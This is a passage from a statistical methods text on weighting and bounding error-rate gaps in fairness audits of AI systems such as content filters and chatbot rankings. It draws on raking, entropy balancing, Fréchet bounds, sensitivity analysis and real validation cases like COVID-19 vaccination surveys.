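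To get a confidence interval for the gap, the auditor squares each cell's share of its group, multiplies by r(1 − r)/n for that cell, and adds the results for all four cells. The square root of the sum is the standard error, 2.9 points. The 95% interval for the gap of 5.5 points is about −0.1 to 11.1 points, so the auditor cannot rule out a gap of zero.

That calculation treats the weights as fixed. If the auditor had drawn 1,000 people at random, a second draw would have had a different mix of ages and groups, and so different weights. Allowing for this variation gives a slightly wider interval, from −0.3 to 11.3. A simple way to include it is to bootstrap, which means drawing 1,000 records from the sample with replacement, raking them, calculating the gap, and repeating the process a few thousand times.

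Half of the variance comes from the 50 older people in group 1. Recruiting more of them would reduce it, but would also change the raked estimate of the gap. Suppose the auditor adds 50 older people from group 1 and the filter wrongly flags 30% of their posts too. The error rate in each cell and the official margins stay the same, but the sample's odds ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. After raking, 42.9% of group 1 is older instead of 31.5%, and the gap is 8.3 points instead of 5.5. A sample with equal numbers in all four cells would give 10 points. An auditor who recruits by cell sets the odds ratio, and raking to separate margins preserves it, so the measured gap depends on how many people the auditor recruited in each cell. Such a sample needs to be weighted to a cross-tabulation instead.

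Reporting the absolute size of the gap adds another error, because chance differences in either direction count as gaps. Ceross and Zhu calculated that when the true error rate is 50% in both groups, samples of 25 people from one group and 100 from the other show an average gap of 8.9 points. With samples of 500 and 2,000, the average is 2.0 points. Keeping the sign avoids this error, because positive and negative differences cancel on average.

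### Uncertainty in the published figures

The published averages may themselves come from a sample. Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing*, warned that weighting to such averages supports conclusions only about the particular people who were in that sample, and not about the population they came from. Sheng and colleagues fill this gap with a variance formula. If the published averages come from m people, the variance of the weighted error rate is approximately

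Var(U)/n + ωᵀΣ*ω/m

where U = π(x)·[(y − μ) − ωᵀ(Φ(x) − φ*)]

In the first term, y is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, μ is the weighted error rate, and π(x) is the record's weight, scaled to average 1. The vector ω contains the slopes from a weighted regression of errors on the matched characteristics. U is therefore the part of each outcome that the matched characteristics do not explain, multiplied by the weight. In the second term, Σ* is the covariance matrix of those characteristics in the target population. This term is large when the errors depend strongly on characteristics that the survey measured imprecisely. The auditor has no individual records from the target, so Sheng and colleagues estimate Σ* from the weighted source sample. This estimate is valid only if the weights are right.

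In the example, the overall error rate after raking is 12.4%. Its standard error would be 1.12 points if the margins were exact and 1.14 if they came from a survey of only 1,000 people. Raising the official share of older people from 50% to 51% changes the gap by less than 0.1 points. Sampling error in the margins is therefore a minor problem here, much smaller than not knowing the ages within each group.

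### A more flexible weight model

Entropy balancing weights people who are both older and in group 1 by the product of two factors, one for age and one for group. Sheng and colleagues also developed a method that lets the analyst choose another formula for the weights, such as one with an extra factor for that combination. The method sets the formula's parameters so that the weighted records match the published averages, allowing for error in those averages.

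In the simulations, the two populations differed in how two characteristics combined, but the published figures gave only a separate average for each characteristic. With 1,000 source records, averages from about 1,000 target records and a yes-or-no outcome, the unweighted rate was 5.2 points too low. Entropy balancing reduced the error to 1.9 points, but its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 76% of the time, and more data did not remove the bias. The flexible method had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true rate 95% of the time.

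But the researchers had given it the right formula. A formula can have at most one more parameter than there are published averages. The simulations had four averages, and the formula had four parameters because the researchers assumed that two of the published quantities had no direct effect on the weights. That assumption freed a parameter for the combination. An auditor with one margin for group and one for age can have three parameters, and the overall scale, the group factor and the age factor use all three, leaving none for the combination.

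A third margin, such as education, would help only if the auditor could assume that education does not affect the weights once age and group are in the formula. Sheng and colleagues provide a statistical test for such assumptions, which requires more published averages than are needed to fit the formula. They tried three formulas for breast cancer patients, each combining tumour size with another variable. The test rejected the formulas with cancer stage and with a hormone receptor (p < 0.01 for both) but not the one with age (p = 0.26). Passing the test means that the published averages are consistent with the formula, but several formulas that imply different racial gaps could pass.

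### Trimming and shrinking the weights

When a few records have very large weights, analysts often *trim* them by setting a maximum. In the running example, the largest weight is 2.40, for posts by older Black authors. Capping it at 2 raises the effective sample size for Black authors from 242 to 267. It also reduces the older authors' share from 60% to 56%, which moves the false positive rate for Black authors from 10.8% to 11.3% and the gap from 5.1 points to 5.6. Trimming always moves the sample part of the way back to its original mix. The auditor can rake again to restore the margins, but the large weights may return.

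Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, work out how far to move. Their problem is training a model when one group is rarer in the training data than in the target population. Giving the group its full target share removes the bias but makes the model depend heavily on a few records. They prove a bound on the resulting error, and the share that minimises the bound is

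λ* = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × training share

with γ between 0 and 1. The best γ is larger when the smaller group has few records or when the two groups need similar models, and it approaches zero as the data grow. In a simulation with a training share of 10% and a target share of 50%, the best share was about 30%.

The practical gains were modest. In one test on income data, women were 1% of 500 training records and half of the target population. Accuracy was 82.3% with shrunken weights, 81.3% with full weights and 82.1% with no weights. These weights are for training a model. Because they depend only on the group, they would not change the gap between groups in an audit of a finished system.

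An auditor could apply the same idea to the age mix inside a group. For the Black authors in the running example, minimising the expected squared error of the false positive rate would mean counting older authors as 59% of the group instead of 60%, a change hardly worth making. The audit would also then describe a population that does not exist. The auditor should compute the headline figure with the full weights and use trimmed weights to check whether it depends heavily on a few records.

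### Adjusting with a model

An alternative is to fit a statistical model of how results vary between groups and average its predictions over the population. Pollsters do this with multilevel regression and post-stratification, which pulls estimates for small groups towards the average to make them more stable. In a fairness audit, this can also make a real disparity affecting a small group look smaller than it is.

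HUMAINE, a ranking of chatbots, uses a version of this approach. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, the company they work for. Each participant talked to two anonymous chatbots at once and then chose the better one or declared a tie. There were 28 chatbots in all. The model gives each chatbot a general skill θ and adds an adjustment u for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. The score for the whole population is

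θ_pop = θ + (1/√3)·(Σ w_age u_age + Σ w_eth u_eth + Σ w_pol u_pol)

where each w is a group's share of the population. The age adjustments are averaged with age shares, the ethnic adjustments with ethnic shares, and the political adjustments with party shares. Because the adjustments simply add up, the calculation needs only separate margins.

The population shares can affect the ranking. One of Mistral's models came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. On average, a chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

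Petrova and colleagues checked whether adding the effects was reasonable by looking at how often people declared a tie. In the American data, the separate effects of age and ethnicity could not explain 41% of the variation in tie rates between groups. But the variation was small, and no combination differed from the additive prediction by more than 2.0 percentage points. In Britain, one combination of ethnicity and party differed by 8.5 points, though some of those cells were tiny, including one with 26 observations. The researchers kept the additive model partly because nearly half of the three-way cells had fewer than 100 observations. That is reasonable for an overall ranking, but comparing how Black and White adults in the population rate a chatbot would also require the age and party mix within each group.

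The party shares are harder to account for. Petrova and colleagues describe all the weights as census data and give no source for the political ones, but neither the American nor the British census asks which party people support. Prolific must have had some party figures, since *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* lists political affiliation among the quotas for its representative samples. These figures could come from polls, election results or voter registers, which describe different people. Election results leave out everyone who did not vote, and many American states do not register voters by party. Even among polls, the share of independents depends heavily on whether the pollster counts people who lean towards a party as its supporters.

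The effect on HUMAINE's ranking is probably small. Suppose a chatbot's adjustment is 0.2 higher among independents than among everyone else, and the true share of independents is 20 percentage points higher than the share used in the weights. The chatbot's score would then be too low by 0.2 × 0.2/√3, or 0.023. Against an equally good opponent, that changes its share of wins by about one percentage point, which is enough to reorder only chatbots with nearly equal scores. An auditor who weights by party should still name the poll, its date and its question, and repeat the calculation with a second poll.

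## What separate margins leave open about a gap between groups

Raking the 1,000 posts to two official figures, that group 1 makes up 30% of the target population and that older people make up 50%, gave a gap of 5.5 percentage points. Those figures are equally consistent with a gap of zero, a gap of 20 points, or a small gap in the other direction, because the crude gap depends on the age mix within each group, which neither figure describes.

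### One missing number

With two groups and two age bands, everything the margins leave out comes down to a single number. Write t for the share of group 1 that is older. Group 1's older members are then 0.3t of the population, and the remaining 0.5 − 0.3t older people belong to group 0, which is 70% of the population. The error rates were 10% and 30% for younger and older people in group 1, and 5% and 15% in group 0. In percentage points, the groups' overall rates are

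- group 1: 10 + 20t
- group 0: 5 + 10 × (0.5 − 0.3t)/0.7

and the gap is 24.3t − 2.1. Group 1 is small enough to be entirely younger or entirely older without contradicting either official figure, so t can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Older share of group 1 | Older share of group 0 | Group 1 error rate | Group 0 error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.4% | 10.0% | 12.1% | −2.1 |
| 31.5% (raking) | 57.9% | 16.3% | 10.8% | 5.5 |
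| 40% | 54.3% | 18.0% | 10.4% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| 100% | 28.6% | 30.0% | 7.9% | 22.1 |

If the census office then published a cross-tabulation showing that 40% of group 1 is older, the gap would be 7.6 points and the raked estimate would be two points too low. Collecting more posts would not have revealed this. Even with a million posts per cell to estimate the four error rates precisely, the gap could still be anywhere from −2.1 to 22.1 points.

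Margins can be more informative than this. If P is group 1's share of the population and Q is the share of older people, then

max(0, (P + Q − 1)/P) ≤ t ≤ min(1, Q/P)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. If only 10% of the population were older, at most a third of group 1 could be older, and the gap would have to lie between 3.6 and 11.7 points. The margins would then be enough to show that the filter makes more errors on group 1. But a group smaller than every age band can have any age mix, so margins are least informative about small minorities, which are often the groups an audit is about.

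Rough knowledge of t can be enough to show that the gap is positive and to limit its size. The gap is positive whenever more than 8.8% of group 1 is older, and an auditor may be able to show that much from an old census or a modest survey. If the older share of group 1 is also known to be no larger than that of group 0, then t is at most 50% and the gap is at most 10.0 points. An auditor who could defend both that upper limit and a lower limit of 20% for t could publish a gap of between 2.7 and 10.0 points.

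The margins do determine one kind of disparity, the average within-cell gap over the population's ages. In the sample, the within-cell gap is 5 points among younger people and 15 among older people. Half the population is older, so the average is 10 points, whatever t is.

### What raking assumes about who joined the sample

Raking arrives at 31.5% by keeping the sample's odds ratio of 3. To see when that is right, write s(a, x) for the chance that a person in a given cell enters the sample. A cell's share of the sample is proportional to its share of the population times s, so

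sample odds ratio = population odds ratio × [s(1, younger)·s(0, older)] / [s(1, older)·s(0, younger)]

The last factor is 1 if being older multiplies the chance of joining by the same amount in both groups. There is then no *interaction* between group and age in who joins, and raking recovers the population's table apart from sampling error. In the example, if 40% of group 1 is really older, there was an interaction, because being older multiplied the chance of joining by 0.50 in group 1 and by 0.84 in group 0.

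Such interactions are common. *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting* (Caughey and colleagues, 2020) discusses American opinion polls from 1936 to 1945, in which Black Southerners were even rarer than the separate shortages of Black people and Southerners would suggest. An auditor recruiting online could easily face the same problem with older members of a group that has poor internet access. The paper on *balance* also warns analysts not to assume that a raked sample has the population's joint distribution.

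Raking is one of several ways to fit a table to known margins. Little and Wu (1991), in *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins*, compared it with three others, including when the sample comes from a different population than the target. All four methods change the sample's cells as little as possible to match the margins, but they use different measures of change. When the sample is a random draw from the target, the choice of method stops mattering as the sample grows. When it isn't, each method gives the maximum-likelihood estimate under its own model of how the two populations differ. Yi and Bhattacharya (2016), in *Constrained Inference When the Sampled and Target Populations Differ*, write out these models, which are given below in terms of s. A quantity is "additive" if it is the sum of a number for the group and a number for the age band.

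| Method | Correct if this is additive | Older share of group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1/s | 28.9% | 4.9 |
| Raking | log s | 31.5% | 5.5 |
| Maximum likelihood under random sampling | s | 35.1% | 6.4 |
| Minimum chi-squared | s² | 39.2% | 7.4 |

The last two columns apply the methods to the running example. The four methods give four different gaps from the same posts and official figures, and the data give no basis for choosing among them. Reporting "4.9 to 7.4" as the uncertainty would also be a mistake, because all four methods use the sample's pattern of ages within groups, and all four gaps are badly wrong if that pattern is.

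In simulations and on data from a health survey, Little and Wu found that raking and maximum likelihood did better than minimum chi-squared, and that least squares did worst. The sampled and census populations can differ greatly. In the health survey figures that Yi and Bhattacharya reproduce, one of two income groups was 53% of the sample and 32% of the census. Yi and Bhattacharya also ran simulations in which the analyst knew only inequalities, such as one cell being larger than another. Raking did best with some kinds of inequality but did worse than least squares and minimum chi-squared with others. These results weakly support raking as a reasonable default when nothing is known about how people joined the sample. For margins that themselves come from a survey, *Bayes-raking* (2019) describes a version of raking that matches them only approximately.

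The early polls also show how a joint table from one year can help when another year's is missing. Researchers wanted to weight the polls by race, region and phone ownership. In 1940, Black Southerners were 6% of the population and Southerners with a phone were 5%, so the share of Black Southerners with a phone could have been anything from zero to 83%. Assuming that race and phone ownership were unrelated within the South gives 20%. But in 1960, when the census first asked about phones, 70% of White Southerners and 39% of Black Southerners had one, so the assumption was almost certainly wrong for 1940 too. Caughey and colleagues describe a model by Caughey and Wang in which the share of each cell changes gradually from year to year. The 1960 table then informs the estimates for earlier years, which show a clear racial gap in 1940 even though the 1940 figures contain no direct evidence of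 one. An auditor could use an older cross-tabulation in the same way, assuming that the relation between age and group has changed slowly.

### Why the overall rate can be right and the gap wrong

Entropy balancing gives the right overall error rate if either of two models holds, but this double robustness does not extend to the crude gap. In the additive version of the earlier example, where age and group have additive effects, the error rate for older people in group 1 is 20% instead of 30%. The overall rate is then 11.5% for any t and the within-cell gap is 5 points, so neither requires a census table. The crude gap still depends on t. It equals 14.3t − 2.1 points and ranges from −2.1 to 12.1.

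The reason lies in which averages the weights match. Let A = 1 for group 1 and X = 1 for older people, and suppose that each person's error rate is b₀ + b₁A + b₂X. With weights pᵢ that sum to one, the weighted overall rate is

Σ pᵢ(b₀ + b₁Aᵢ + b₂Xᵢ) = b₀ + 0.3b₁ + 0.5b₂

because the weights force the averages of A and X to equal the official 30% and 50%. This is essentially the proof that Sheng and colleagues give. For group 1 alone, the weighted rate is

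Σ pᵢAᵢ(b₀ + b₁Aᵢ + b₂Xᵢ) / Σ pᵢAᵢ = b₀ + b₁ + b₂ · (Σ pᵢAᵢXᵢ)/0.3

The sum Σ pᵢAᵢXᵢ is the weighted share of people who are both older and in group 1. Neither official figure constrains it, so entropy balancing takes it from the sample. Of the two models that can each protect the overall rate, only one also protects the gap. In that model, the logarithm of the correct weight is additive in group and age. If this holds, the weights are right in every cell, so the gap is right too. Raking relies on the same assumption.

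Phillippo and colleagues list the same two options for drug companies that have only a competitor's published margins. The company can assume that the outcome does not depend on how the patients' characteristics are correlated, or it can use the correlations from its own trial. Either option is open to a company estimating the average outcome in the competitor's trial, but an auditor comparing two groups can use only the second, because the correlation between group and age is part of what the crude gap measures.

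It is also hard to tell whether effects add. In the original example, being older added 20 points in group 1 and 10 in group 0. The difference of 10 points has a standard error of 7.2, so those 1,000 posts are consistent with effects that add exactly.

The remedy is to match tables of X within A. Caughey and colleagues advise also breaking the population figures down by gender when the quantities of interest are averages for men and for women. If the matched figures include the share of older people in group 1, Σ pᵢAᵢXᵢ equals its population value, and the group rates are also correct under the linear model. With several adjustment variables, such as age and education, whose effects are additive within each group, matching a table of age by group and a table of education by group gives the crude gap exactly, without a table of all three.

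### Bounds with more variables

With more cells there is no single t to vary, but a computer can find the smallest and largest possible gap by *linear programming*, a standard method for optimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Write π(a, x) for the unknown population share of a cell, P(a) for the official share of group a and Q(x) for the official share of people with X = x. The programme is to minimise, and then maximise,

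Σₓ π(1, x)·r(1, x)/P(1) − Σₓ π(0, x)·r(0, x)/P(0)

subject to π(a, x) ≥ 0, Σₓ π(a, x) = P(a) and Σₐ π(a, x) = Q(x)

Here r(a, x) is the error rate in cell (a, x), taken from the source sample. When X combines several variables, each published figure supplies one equation for the unknown cell shares. Two groups, six age bands and four levels of education make 48 unknown shares. The separate margins for group, age and education give 10 independent equations, which leaves 38 shares free to vary. Tables of age by group and education by group give 18 independent equations instead of 10. The auditor can also add other credible constraints, such as "no more than half of group 1 is older".

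Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, tested bounds of this kind on a related problem, in which a bank has records of savings and occupation but not ethnicity, and a census table gives occupation by ethnicity. They simulated 25,000 such cases with three yes-or-no variables, and in each tried up to 10,000 joint distributions that fitted the available tables. The resulting range contained the true difference in approval rates in every case. Its average width was 57 percentage points, on a scale from −100 to 100.

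Ramineni and colleagues also suggest using the average over all the joint distributions as an estimate. They report an average error of only 0.2 points, but the errors had a standard deviation of 15 points and cancelled out across a thousand randomly generated populations, each paired with 25 sets of tables, whereas an auditor has one population. Their result on a real income dataset is better evidence for the method. Every ratio of approval rates that fitted the data was below 0.8, the usual US threshold for concern, so the missing table could not have changed the verdict.

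In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) study two datasets that cannot be linked person by person, one with the system's decisions and one with people's race. They prove that these data do not determine disparities except under unrealistically strong conditions, and conclude that "any single point estimate thereof is fundamentally spurious". Their alternative is the set of all disparities that fit both datasets. This set can establish that a disparity exists if it excludes zero, and serves as a warning if it is wide. "Spurious" is a fair description of a raked gap reported alone, but seems too harsh when the author explains and defends the assumption behind it.

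The same reasoning covers a sample that lacks the protected attribute, such as Casual Conversations v2, which does not record race. In *Accounting for Missing Covariates in Heterogeneous Treatment Estimation*, Yamin, Sharma and colleagues (2024) study the medical version, where a hospital has data on its patients that the original trial did not record. Suppose a speech recogniser fails on 18% of the recordings from one age band in one state, and the census shows that 40% of the people in that cell are Black. The failure rates for Black and non-Black speakers, weighted 40 to 60, must average 18%, so the rate for Black speakers can be anything from 0 to 45%. If 95% of the people in the cell were Black, it would have to lie between 13.7% and 18.9%. As Yamin and colleagues find for treatment effects, the bounds are useful only when the recorded variables are strongly associated with the missing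 one. The bounds also require the racial mix within each cell to be the same in the dataset as in the census, which is a strong assumption for a sample of paid volunteers.

False positive rates make the programme harder to solve. If harmless posts are more common among older people, the number of harmless posts from each group also depends on the unknown shares, so each group's rate becomes one linear expression divided by another. The auditor can fix a value for each denominator, solve the programme, and repeat this for all possible values.

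Sampling error widens the range further. In the example, the standard error is 2.8 points at the lower end and 6.5 at the upper end, where the estimate depends on just 50 posts by older people in group 1. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors turns a range of −2.1 to 22.1 into one of −7.6 to 35.0. With many cells, random error can also change which joint distribution gives the extreme value, and simple standard errors become unreliable. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) addresses this by smoothing the programme slightly and correcting the resulting bias.

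### When the cell rates themselves are wrong

So far we have assumed that the four error rates are correct for the target population, apart from sampling error. Even a full cross-tabulation cannot guarantee this, because the transport condition may fail in any cell. But the auditor can calculate how badly the condition would have to fail to change the conclusion.

Take the case where the cross-tabulation shows that 40% of group 1 is older and the gap is 7.6 points. Any of the following would erase it:

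- The error rate in both of group 1's cells is 7.6 points lower in the population than in the sample.
- The rate for older people in group 1 is 11.1% instead of 30%.
- All of group 1's rates are 3.8 points too high and all of group 0's are 3.8 points too low.

An error in the rate for younger people in group 1 could not close the gap alone, because a gap of 1.6 points would remain even if that rate were zero. In general, if each cell's rate may be off by up to d points, the gap may be off by up to 2d. This error adds to the uncertainty from having only separate margins, so with d = 3 the gap could be anywhere from −8.1 to 28.1 points.

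Fixed amounts are awkward when some rates are near zero, and *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a multiplier, Λ, instead. At Λ = 1, outcomes in the two populations are distributed identically within each cell, and as Λ grows the bounds widen towards the worst case. An audit can use a simple version that lets the odds of an error in each cell be up to Λ times higher or lower than in the sample. At Λ = 1.2, the 7.6-point gap becomes a range from 3.4 to 11.8 points, and by Λ = 1.4 the range just includes zero. The auditor can plot the range against Λ and let readers decide how large a Λ to allow.

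Choosing d requires some idea of what size of error is realistic. In the earlier dialect example, one cell's rate fell six points, from 18% to 12%, with no change to the filter. Auditors can get more direct evidence by recruiting through two channels, such as a paid panel and a community organisation, and comparing error rates in the same cell. If the transport condition holds for both, the rates should agree apart from chance. A clear disagreement indicates that at least one channel is unrepresentative within that cell, and its size suggests a value for d.

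Agreement between channels proves much less, because both may share a fault, such as everyone in both writing for pay. It is therefore best to pick channels that differ in the most worrying respect. The comparison also needs a lot of data. If 150 posts from each channel gave error rates of 10% and 16%, the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of 7.6 points. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 490 posts per channel in every cell tested.

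Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, offer two checks that need no new data. One is for a variable that the sample records but the population figures lack. The analyst assumes a population average for it, rakes again with that figure included, and repeats this over the plausible range. They tried it on a poll of Michigan voters before the 2020 presidential election. About 67% of the weighted respondents were following the election very closely, and people who follow politics are more likely to answer polls. When they varied this share from 0% to 100%, the predicted result hardly moved.

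The omitted variable can be a combination of variables already in the weights. For the auditor, the obvious candidate is being both older and in group 1. Adding the share of people who are both to the raking, and varying it from 0% to 30% of the population, reproduces the range from −2.1 to 22.1. Dialect is another candidate, if the auditor recorded it. Because the result is a gap between groups, the auditor has to vary the dialect share separately within each group.

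Their other check is for variables that nobody recorded. They show that the bias in a weighted average is

ρ · √( var(Y) · var(w) · R²/(1 − R²) )

where Y is the outcome and w the weights, scaled to average 1. R² is the share of the variance of the ideal weights that comes from the error in the actual ones, and ρ is the correlation between that error and the outcome. An omitted variable therefore does no harm unless it affects both who answers and what they answer. The *robustness value* summarises the formula as the smallest share of both the ideal weights and the outcome that the error must explain to overturn the result. The Michigan poll put Joe Biden 4.6 points ahead and had a robustness value of 0.11. In North Carolina he was 0.4 points behind, with a value of 0.01. The actual results were a lead of 2.8 points and a deficit of 1.4, so both polls had the right winner, North Carolina's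 with much less to spare.

To judge whether 0.11 is a lot, Hartman and Huang suggest leaving out a variable that the weights do include, such as education, and measuring how much error that causes. This benchmark is essential because the robustness value alone can mislead. The value rises towards 1 as the weights become more equal, so an audit that barely adjusted its sample can look extremely robust simply because the auditor failed to adjust for what matters. The formula also applies to only one weighted average, so the auditor would have to use it for each group separately.

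### A bound from partial records of the target population

An auditor may have more than separate margins but less than a full cross-tabulation. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, consider a hospital that has trained a model on its own patients and wants to know how badly the model might perform in the national population. The hospital knows the joint national distribution of a few variables that influence who becomes a patient, such as age and income, but only the means and variances of the rest.

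They calculate the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, on the hospital's records, and multiply each record's loss by two numbers. One is the ordinary weight for the variables with full national data. The other allows for the remaining selection variables, called U*:

φ = max over u* of P(record | u*, known variables) / P(record | known variables)

Both probabilities come from the hospital's data. Their ratio is how much more common this kind of record would be if everybody with the same known variables also had the value of U* that makes it most common. The weighted average of the losses is at least as large as the true national average under three assumptions: loss is never negative, every kind of person in the country appears in the hospital's data, and being a patient there is unrelated to anything else about the person once all the selection variables, known and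 unknown, are fixed. The third assumption is a transport condition, but it allows for variables without full national figures.

The method identifies U* by finding variables whose national averages the weights can match only if those variables are given a role in selection. This worked fairly well in tests, but it can only find variables that the hospital recorded.

Most of the testing used data from All of Us, an American research programme that collects health data from volunteers. In these tests, 255,612 participants served as the population, biased selection from it was simulated, and models were trained to predict various diseases. The bound was at or above the true loss in 97% of tests. The estimate from weighting by the known variables alone was at or above the true loss in 82% of tests, compared with 79% for raking and 74% for entropy balancing.

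The comparison is a little unfair to the other methods, which aim to estimate the loss rather than to stay above it. An unbiased estimate would fall below the true loss about half the time. On average, raking was 0.01 below the true loss and the bound was 0.06 above it, so raking was more accurate, though the bound was safer against understating the loss. The bound's weights were also very uneven. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 records with those weights would give about as much precision as 38 equally weighted records, compared with about 217 for raking.

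A harder test used MIMIC-IV, the records of over 200,000 emergency patients at one American hospital, with All of Us as the target. The selection was real, and nobody knew its causes. The researchers could check the bound for predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where it came close to the true loss and did much better than the other methods. They could not check it for predicting death in hospital, because All of Us lacked some of the variables. Only two cases were verified, and All of Us, as a volunteer programme, represents the country imperfectly.

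Liu and colleagues also propose a test of the transport condition that resembles the comparison of two recruitment channels. They estimate how likely each person was to enter the data, then check whether people who were likely to enter look like people who were unlikely to but have the same selection variables. Everyone compared did enter the data, so the test can miss a way in which they all differ from people who did not.

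Liu and colleagues' method bounds a model's average loss over a whole population, and they leave bounds for subgroups to future work. An auditor could improvise bounds on the gap between two groups by combining the upper bound for one with the lower bound for the other. In the running example, where age is the variable lacking full data, the bounds are 10% to 30% for one group and 5% to 15% for the other, so the gap lies between −5 points (10% − 15%) and 25 points (30% − 5%). The linear programme gave a range of −2.1 to 22.1 points from the same data. This range is narrower because the programme uses the official age figure to limit how many people can be older, while Liu and colleagues use such averages only to decide which variables matter.

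## How weighting has performed where the true answer was known

Researchers can test a weighted estimate if they know the true figure for the target population and leave it out of the calculation. Liu and colleagues tested their bound this way, mostly on samples with simulated bias. Surveys, repeated experiments and models used in new places provide harder tests, because nobody designed the differences between source and target.

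### Vaccination surveys

In the first half of 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three of the surveys with the CDC's count of first doses.

| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
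|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Recruitment | Facebook news feed | Text message and email | Post, to a standing panel |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, race, education | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, party (some waves) |
| Overestimate, mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

Delphi-Facebook's error came partly from leaving education and race out of its weights. In late March, only 21% of its weighted sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults, and 6% were Black, compared with 12%. Both groups had lower vaccination rates, so weighting to both variables would have brought the estimate closer to the truth. But the Household Pulse did weight to both, and its estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues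 suggest politics and rural residence as possible reasons, since both are correlated with vaccination and neither large survey weighted to them. The Census Bureau, which runs the Household Pulse, is not allowed to ask people about their politics.

The researchers also weighted one wave of the better sample, Axios-Ipsos, only to age and gender. Its error grew by one point, leaving the estimate two points too high, while Delphi-Facebook's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high. Most of the difference between the two surveys therefore came from recruitment. Ipsos invites people by post and gives internet access to those who have none. That wave included only 21 such people, but leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC figure, so a small sample did not by itself prevent error.

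A formula explains why the huge samples did not help. For an unweighted average,

error = ρ · √((N − n)/n) · σ

where N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between a person's outcome and whether the survey has that person's answer. With 250,000 respondents from 255 million adults, the square root is about 32. If half of all adults have had the vaccine, σ is 0.5, and a correlation of just 0.01 produces an error of 16 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 a week of Delphi-Facebook responses was worth fewer than ten responses from a true random sample. The effective sample size that an auditor computes from the weights gives no warning of this, because it measures only the loss of precision.

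Such errors cancel in a comparison between groups only if they affect the groups equally. The vaccination surveys offer a partial test of whether they do, because the CDC also published figures for each state. In March, the two large surveys' rankings of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's, with rank correlations of 0.31 for Delphi-Facebook and 0.26 for the Household Pulse (1 would be perfect agreement). By May the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, although the overall estimates had become worse. Comparisons between groups can therefore be more accurate than the overall figure or just as bad, and an auditor cannot tell which from the survey data alone.

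### Opt-in panels and the Xbox polls

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy ran a broader test for the Pew Research Center, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018). They used more than 30,000 interviews with members of online panels that anyone can join and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. Their best adjustment removed only about 30% of the bias. The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Raking did nearly as well as much more elaborate techniques, and adding political variables to the demographic ones helped more than changing the method.

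The best-known success used a much more skewed sample. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed polls taken by about 346,000 people on Xbox game consoles before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample, and 65% of respondents were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The researchers used multilevel regression and post-stratification to adjust for sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Their estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts.

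The Xbox team had two advantages over a typical auditor. First, a person's party and previous vote predict the next vote very well, so people in the same cell tended to vote alike. The vaccination surveys had no equally good predictor of who would get vaccinated. Second, the team could build a full cross-tabulation from exit-poll records of individual voters.

Age and race are weak predictors of a content filter's mistakes. In the running example, they explain about 4% of the variance in which harmless posts the filter flags, and the rest depends on what the posts say. The equivalent of a previous vote would be dialect or topic, for which no census has figures. An auditor should calculate how much of the variance the weighting variables explain before relying on the weights. A low value means that people in the same cell could easily differ between the sample and the population, though it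 does not prove that the weighted rate is wrong.

### Experiments repeated at many sites

When researchers run the same experiment in many places, they can predict one site's results from another's and then check the prediction. *Is it who you are or where you are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed three American welfare-to-work programmes from 1988 to 1994, with 59 sites and 69,399 participants. The organisers had randomly assigned participants to job training or to a group that could not attend. The training had a larger effect on employment at some sites than at others. To find out whether this was because the sites served different people, Lu and colleagues weighted every site to the same population, using 23 characteristics such as previous earnings and schooling.

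If those characteristics had explained the differences, the sites would have agreed after weighting, apart from chance. But the standard deviation of the effects fell only from 6.0 percentage points to 5.7, so the characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation:

1 − (5.7/6.0)² ≈ 0.10

This figure is imprecise. The confidence interval for the second standard deviation runs from 3.6 to 8.3 points, and at 3.6 the characteristics would have explained 64%. Weighting also reduced the median site's effective sample size from 729 to 181. It changed one conclusion, about which of the three programmes looked least effective.

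Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) ran a larger test in *Beyond Reweighting*, using 680 studies at 65 sites. The studies came from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, the researchers took the full data from one and only the participants' characteristics from the other, such as age, gender, education and political ideology. They predicted a 95% interval for the second site's result and checked whether it contained the actual result.

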